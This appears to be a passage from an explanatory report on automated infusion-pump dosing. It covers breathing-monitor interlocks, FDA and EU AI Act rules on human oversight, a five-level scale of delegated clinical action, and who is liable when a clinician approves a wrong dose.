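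As with two nurses, the two sensors' errors overlap in practice, for example when a restless patient disturbs both. The sensors also fail in different ways. The carbon dioxide sensor can falsely indicate that breathing has stopped if its tube slips from the nose. If the patient is receiving extra oxygen, the oxygen sensor's reading can stay normal for some time after breathing has slowed.

BD has sold a version for its Alaris system that pauses the painkiller pump when a breathing measurement crosses the hospital's limits. Interlocks are still not standard. They require a continuous monitor for each patient, and many ordinary wards still rely on a nurse's checks every few hours, although the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation has called for continuous electronic monitoring of patients on opioids after surgery since 2011. Pumps and monitors from different manufacturers often cannot exchange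 commands. No large trial appears to have tested whether interlocks save lives.

### What a second person and a second device can detect

A second nurse examines the cause of an error before the drug flows, while the interlock detects its effect on the patient afterward.

| Problem with an opioid infusion | Second nurse at the pump | Breathing monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Dose typed in the wrong field | Yes, if she compares both numbers with the order | Only if breathing slows |
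| Syringe stronger than the setting | Yes, if she reads the label | Only if breathing slows |
| Outdated request on the screen | Yes, if she checks the current order | Only if breathing slows |
| Pump delivers too much after the nurses leave | No | Only if breathing slows |
| Patient unusually sensitive to a correct dose | Rarely | Yes, when breathing slows |
| Pump stops, or delivers too little | No, if it happens later | No |

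The breathing monitor has the advantage of working throughout the infusion, regardless of what went wrong. A second nurse can prevent the error and can also notice a dose that is too low, which the monitor cannot detect.

A second check helps only if it does not share the first one's fault. If an arterial pressure sensor is at the wrong height, a second program that reads it will use the same false pressure. An arm cuff would show a different pressure. Cuffs are slower and less reliable in severe shock, so if the two readings disagree, the system should call a nurse to the bedside instead of stopping the norepinephrine.

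## Laws, standards and proposed rules on delegating dose decisions

Neither US nor EU law lists the dose changes that a pump may make without a clinician's approval. Regulators decide which devices manufacturers may sell and for what use, and hospitals and physicians decide how much to rely on them. If a patient is harmed, a court may have to decide whether the person who approved the dose was at fault.

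### When dosing software is a medical device in the US

The FDA can require evidence from a dosing program's developer only if the program is a medical device. Congress excluded some decision-support software from that category in 2016. The agency's current reading of the exclusion is in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that it revised in January. Software escapes device regulation only if it meets all four criteria:

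1. It does not analyze medical images, signals from laboratory diagnostic devices, or patterns or signals from monitoring equipment.
2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information.
3. It supports a health professional's decision or makes recommendations to that professional.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they need not rely primarily on the software.

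The fourth criterion matters most for clinician approval. The FDA expects the software to show which patient data it used and to explain in plain language how it reached its advice. A clinician in a hurry is unlikely to review this information, so the FDA treats software for time-critical decisions as a device. JD Supra's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator* also lists time-critical use among the features that can bring even lower-risk software under FDA oversight.

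For example, a patient in intensive care might be receiving 3 units of insulin per hour. The software predicted a glucose of 7.0 mmol/L, but the nurse enters 8.0. The software then lowers its estimate of the patient's insulin sensitivity and proposes 4 units per hour, which the nurse would set on the pump by hand.

| Criterion | The insulin proposal | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| No signals or patterns | The glucose comes from separate blood samples, not a continuous sensor | Probably |
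| Medical information | The inputs are glucose, weight, feeding and past insulin | Yes |
| Supports a decision | The nurse decides, but the software offers only one rate | Uncertain |
| Independent review | The nurse can check the glucose and feeding, but not the estimated insulin sensitivity | Probably not |

According to National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026), the FDA will ease enforcement for certain software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment when only one option is clinically appropriate. It is hard to argue that only one insulin rate is appropriate, since 3.8 units per hour would usually work as well as 4.

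To meet the fourth criterion, the developer would have to let clinicians review the hidden estimate. The screen could show that the last reading was 1.0 mmol/L above the forecast although feeding had not changed, and that the software has therefore lowered its estimate of the patient's response to insulin. A nurse who knew the patient had just received a steroid could then see that the software had not accounted for it.

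If the software sent the accepted rate to the pump, as Space GlucoseControl does, it would be a device no matter how well it explained its proposals, because it would control the pump. Software that proposes norepinephrine doses is easier to classify because it fails two criteria. It reads a continuous pressure signal, and the dose decision is time-critical.

The fourth criterion is weak because a program can meet it by letting nurses review its proposals, even if they accept every one unread. Meeting it also removes the FDA's own review, so patients depend more on the nurses' checking. The experiments on automation bias suggest that an opportunity to review advice is weak evidence that people will catch errors.

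The rules may change again. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics of the 2022 version, including the chairman of the Senate health committee, thought it added conditions not in the statute. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, note that the FDA issued the new version without seeking public comment, which is unusual for changes of this size. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the agency also aims to finalize separate guidance on AI-enabled devices over the coming year.

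### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies its main requirements to "high-risk" systems. AI in a medical device is high-risk if an outside body must assess the device before sale, which covers most dosing software. Some pump controllers may not count as AI, because the Act defines AI as software that infers from its inputs how to produce its outputs. A proportional-integral controller applies a fixed formula that engineers wrote, so it probably falls outside the definition. The insulin algorithm eMPC, which keeps revising its estimate of the patient, is harder to classify.

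Article 14 requires manufacturers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. In proportion to the risk, the person in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it is malfunctioning
- remain aware of automation bias, especially when the system recommends decisions
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output
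- intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state

A separate article requires hospitals to assign this work to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A nurse arguably lacks the authority if she must call a physician before rejecting an insulin proposal, and she lacks the support if she must answer 288 requests in a shift, regardless of her training.

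A manufacturer could try to meet the duty on automation bias in Article 14 of the EU AI Act with only a warning in the manual and a training module, although general warnings have done little in experiments. Testing whether clinicians catch deliberately wrong dose proposals would give much better evidence of effective oversight, but Article 14 does not require it. The article requires a second person's confirmation only for certain systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, not for drug doses.

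The duty to provide a stop control should be applied carefully to infusions. Pressing "stop" on a closed-loop norepinephrine system should stop the algorithm but keep the pump running at a fallback rate, because stopping the infusion itself would hardly be safe.

These duties are now due to apply to medical devices from August 2, 2028. The original date was August 2, 2027, but negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed in May 2026 to postpone it. The European Commission also proposed in December 2025 to remove medical devices from the direct scope of the high-risk requirements. If that becomes law, Article 14 may apply to pumps only through later changes to the rules on medical devices.

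### A five-level scale of delegation

In *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Journal of Medical Internet Research, 2026), Liu and Liu propose a more precise vocabulary. Their scale classifies software mainly by who has the authority to act and whether a person authorizes each action. The pump examples in the table apply their definitions to systems covered earlier.

| Level | What happens | Pump example |
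|---|---|---|
| A0: informational support | Software presents information | A screen that plots glucose and past insulin rates |
| A1: advisory decision support | Software recommends, and a person acts | Burn Navigator, whose user sets the pump by hand |
| A2: human-confirmed execution | Software prepares an action and releases it after a person authorizes it | Space GlucoseControl, and the French fluid trial |
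| A3: bounded delegated action | Software acts within limits, without approval in each case | Closed-loop norepinephrine or propofol |
| A4: adaptive autonomous management | Software manages care more broadly and adapts as it goes | No clear example among hospital pumps |

Advisor Pro, which proposes settings for home insulin pumps, fits A1 best because a physician approves the settings but the patient must still enter them. Autoprogramming resembles A2 in its mechanics, although a physician chose the dose.

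The distinction between A2 and A3 matters most for dose changes. A2 requires someone to give explicit and informed authorization for each change before it happens, while A3 relies on earlier authorization that covered a whole class of changes. A pump that prompts a nurse to approve a new rate, but makes the change anyway if nobody answers within four minutes, therefore belongs at A3 whenever the prompt goes unanswered, even though its screen looks just like an A2 system's.

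Liu and Liu classify each combination of task and action separately, which suits pumps well. Sedasys, for example, could reduce propofol by itself (level A3), but only the clinical team could increase it. An interlock that stops an opioid pump is also at A3, and few clinicians would object to it. The level describes how much authority the software has, so it is a poor guide to danger on its own.

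The word "informed" is the difficult part of A2. A system is at A2 if a nurse reads each proposal before accepting it, even if she accepts 99.6% of them. If she accepts them unread, the software is in effect making the decisions, but without the limits and monitoring that a hospital would demand of an A3 system. Liu and Liu propose controls to keep human review effective and call for independent tests of whether different people would classify the same system alike.

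Jia, Evans and colleagues (2025) propose in *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* that software act alone on patients who meet set criteria and support the clinician with the others. In an infusion pump, this could mean automatic dose changes for stable patients and clinician approval for unstable ones, but unstable patients are the least able to wait for approval.

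### Permission records and safety cases

Liu and Liu adapt two documents to govern such systems. The first, an "automation scope of practice", borrows its name from the rules on what a licensed nurse or physician may do. It records which actions the software may take and under what conditions. For a closed-loop norepinephrine system, an entry might look like this:

| Item | Hypothetical entry |
|---|---|
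| Permitted | Change norepinephrine by up to 2 ml/h at a time, to a maximum of 15 ml/h |
| Not permitted | Change the pressure target, give fluid or start another drug |
| Patients | Adults after major surgery who have a working arterial line |
| People in charge | A physician sets the target, and the bedside nurse supervises |
| Suspend if | The pressure signal fails, or no nurse is available to take over |

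This resembles a titration order, except that it covers the software's use in every patient who meets the conditions. The physician would still need to order the drug and the target for each patient.

The second document is an "autonomy safety case". Engineers in fields such as nuclear power and rail use safety cases to argue, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Liu and Liu's version bases the software's authority on evidence from the place where it will be used, and states the remaining risks.

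Showing that a controller rarely fails could require many hours of use. Coeckelenbergh and colleagues saw no controller failures in about 52 hours of closed-loop norepinephrine. When no failures occur in *n* hours, the upper 95% confidence limit on the hourly failure rate is roughly 3 ÷ *n*, which in this case is 3 ÷ 52, or about one failure every 17 hours. The true rate is probably far lower, but 52 hours is too short to show that. To support a claim of less than one failure per 1,000 hours, a hospital would need about 3,000 hours without a failure, or 125 patient-days.

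Liu and Liu also want hospitals to withhold, downgrade or suspend an action when the conditions for it no longer hold. Downgrading from A3 to A2 would achieve little if the pressure sensor were at the wrong height, because the nurse would be approving proposals based on the same false reading.

The proposal is a viewpoint, and Liu and Liu say their examples do not establish that delegated action is safe. They treat greater autonomy as optional and think A1 or A2 may remain the right level for some tasks.

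### The US roadmap for clinical AI

In November 2026, the US Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services published the health department's eight-page roadmap for clinical AI. It proposes a "better than today" standard for safety and effectiveness. The government would start with lower-risk uses and allow more autonomy if the evidence supports it (Bettelheim, 2026, *Trump's roadmap to paying for medical AI*).

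For dosing, whether software passes a comparison with "today" depends on the outcome measured and the hospital used as the baseline. The insulin software in the LOGIC-2 trial would pass on time in range but not clearly on severe hypoglycemia. Closed-loop norepinephrine passes easily on time in range, but nobody knows whether it passes on survival or kidney injury. The standard would be lower at a hospital with poor manual titration than at one with good titration.

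The FDA may judge some AI devices by competency, much as hospitals credential physicians, according to *Ten AI uses in anesthesia. Two are ready for cautious use* (2026) from Loading Dose AI, a newsletter for clinicians. A dosing program might then have to handle difficult cases, such as interrupted feeding or a displaced sensor, which would be a useful minimum test. But the roadmap's evidence relies on benchmarks and simulated cases, which cannot show how often a real sensor fails or whether a busy nurse responds.

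The roadmap is not a rule and does not require hospitals to use dosing software. It devotes two sentences to its plan for liability and predicts that clearer pathways will "naturally lead to clearer ownership of liability." This seems doubtful, because a pathway to approval or payment does not settle who pays when an approved dose injures someone.

### The American Medical Association's position

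The American Medical Association, the largest US physicians' group, adopted a policy on the role of AI in medical care at its November 2026 meeting. The AMA distinguishes between using AI as a tool to support care and practicing medicine. According to Loading Dose AI, the policy accepts AI as an assistant working under the treating physician's direction, but opposes licensing it, certifying it or giving it a professional title.

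The policy may allow closed-loop control, because a pump that follows a physician's target and limits is arguably working at the physician's direction, as a nurse does under a titration order. Software that set the target itself would be much harder to reconcile with the policy.

On liability, the AMA wants laws to do the following:

- protect a physician who declines an AI tool or its recommendation
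- place liability on the vendor, manufacturer or distributor when a defective product causes harm even though the physician used it as intended and with sound judgment
- place liability on the vendor and the hospital or insurer when that organization required the tool

These are proposals from the AMA, which represents the physicians they would protect. In intensive care, however, nurses approve most insulin rates. A law that closely followed the AMA's wording could protect the physician who ordered the software but not the nurse who pressed "accept".

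### Who may be liable for an approved dose

*The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026) quotes Brian Anderson, head of the Coalition for Health AI, as saying that in most US states, health care providers remain liable when something goes wrong with an AI tool they are using. However, an injured patient can often make claims against several parties. Suppose a patient's tube feeding stops, but the software still has the old feeding rate and the nurse accepts its proposal of 6 units of insulin per hour. If the patient then has a seizure from hypoglycemia, the nurse may not be the only party facing a claim.

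| Party | A possible claim |
|---|---|
| Nurse | She did not look at the feeding pump beside her |
| Physician | The order gave no instructions for interrupted feeding |
| Hospital | It is generally answerable for its nurse's negligence, and it may have trained her poorly or given her too many patients |
| Software developer | The program did not warn that its feeding data were old |
| Pump manufacturer | The feeding pump did not report that it had stopped |

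The clinician's approval gives the developer a legal defense. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a wrongful death case in Alabama over a tool that screened for heart abnormalities. The developer avoided liability because its license agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. A developer of confirm-before-change software could make the same argument about every dose a clinician approved. The argument would be much weaker for a closed-loop pump, where nobody saw the individual dose in advance. Developers may therefore have a legal reason to prefer an approval button even where it does little for safety.

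Contracts can shift the cost further. Bruce (2026) reports in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* that the AMA's October 2026 framework targets vendors' indemnification clauses. Under such a clause, one party agrees to cover the other's legal losses, so a hospital could have to pay for a developer's mistake.

Federal law can also protect manufacturers from lawsuits. Since the Supreme Court's 2008 decision in Riegel v. Medtronic, patients generally cannot use state law to challenge the design of a device that passed premarket approval, the FDA's strictest review. Most hospital infusion pumps reach the market by an easier route that gives manufacturers much less protection. If the FDA required premarket approval for a closed-loop pump, patients would get a more thoroughly tested device but might find it harder to sue its maker.

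### Blame without the means to judge

Critics of approval as a safeguard argue that it shifts blame to a clinician who could not have judged the proposal. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame for a system's failure as the front of a car absorbs a crash. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) cites an article by Johns Hopkins researchers, who similarly argue that responsibility "unduly shifts" to the human operator because people see the operator as being in control. The researchers noted that physicians were consistently viewed as more liable than vendors, health systems or regulators.

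Mock-jury experiments suggest that rejecting AI advice also carries a legal risk. In simulated cases where a radiologist missed an abnormality that AI had flagged, 72.9% of jurors sided with the patient when it was a brain bleed and 78.7% when it was lung cancer. Jurors sided with the patient less often when the AI had missed the abnormality too. Jurors who learned the AI's error rate were also more lenient toward a radiologist who had disagreed with it.

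If jurors treat dosing the same way, a nurse is legally safer accepting a wrong proposal than overruling a right one, and the software's log would record either choice. That would discourage nurses from disagreeing with the software, which the approval step is supposed to let them do, and it supports the AMA's request to protect clinicians who decline advice. But setting an infusion rate differs from reading a scan, and jurors might be more forgiving of a nurse who gave less insulin than the software proposed.

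The argument about blame is strongest for errors that the nurse could not see. The AMA's general principle, as Tanner reports it, is that accountability should fall on the party best placed to understand a tool's risks and prevent harm. For insulin, that would vary with the cause:

| Cause of the wrong proposal | Could the nurse have noticed? | Best placed to prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| She typed a glucose of 12.5 instead of 7.5 mmol/L | Yes | The nurse, or a hospital that links the meter to the software |
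| The software had an old feeding rate | Usually, if she looked at the feeding pump | The developer and the nurse |
| The software misjudged insulin sensitivity | Rarely | The developer |
| She had hundreds of requests in one shift | Not reliably | The hospital and the developer |

Protecting clinicians from all liability would go too far, because a nurse who ignores a stopped feeding pump has made an avoidable mistake. But holding her responsible for a hidden estimate would be unfair and would not make her better at detecting it. To tell these cases apart, a court would need a record of what the screen showed when she accepted the dose, including the age of each measurement. A log with only the proposed rate and the word "accepted" would favor the developer.
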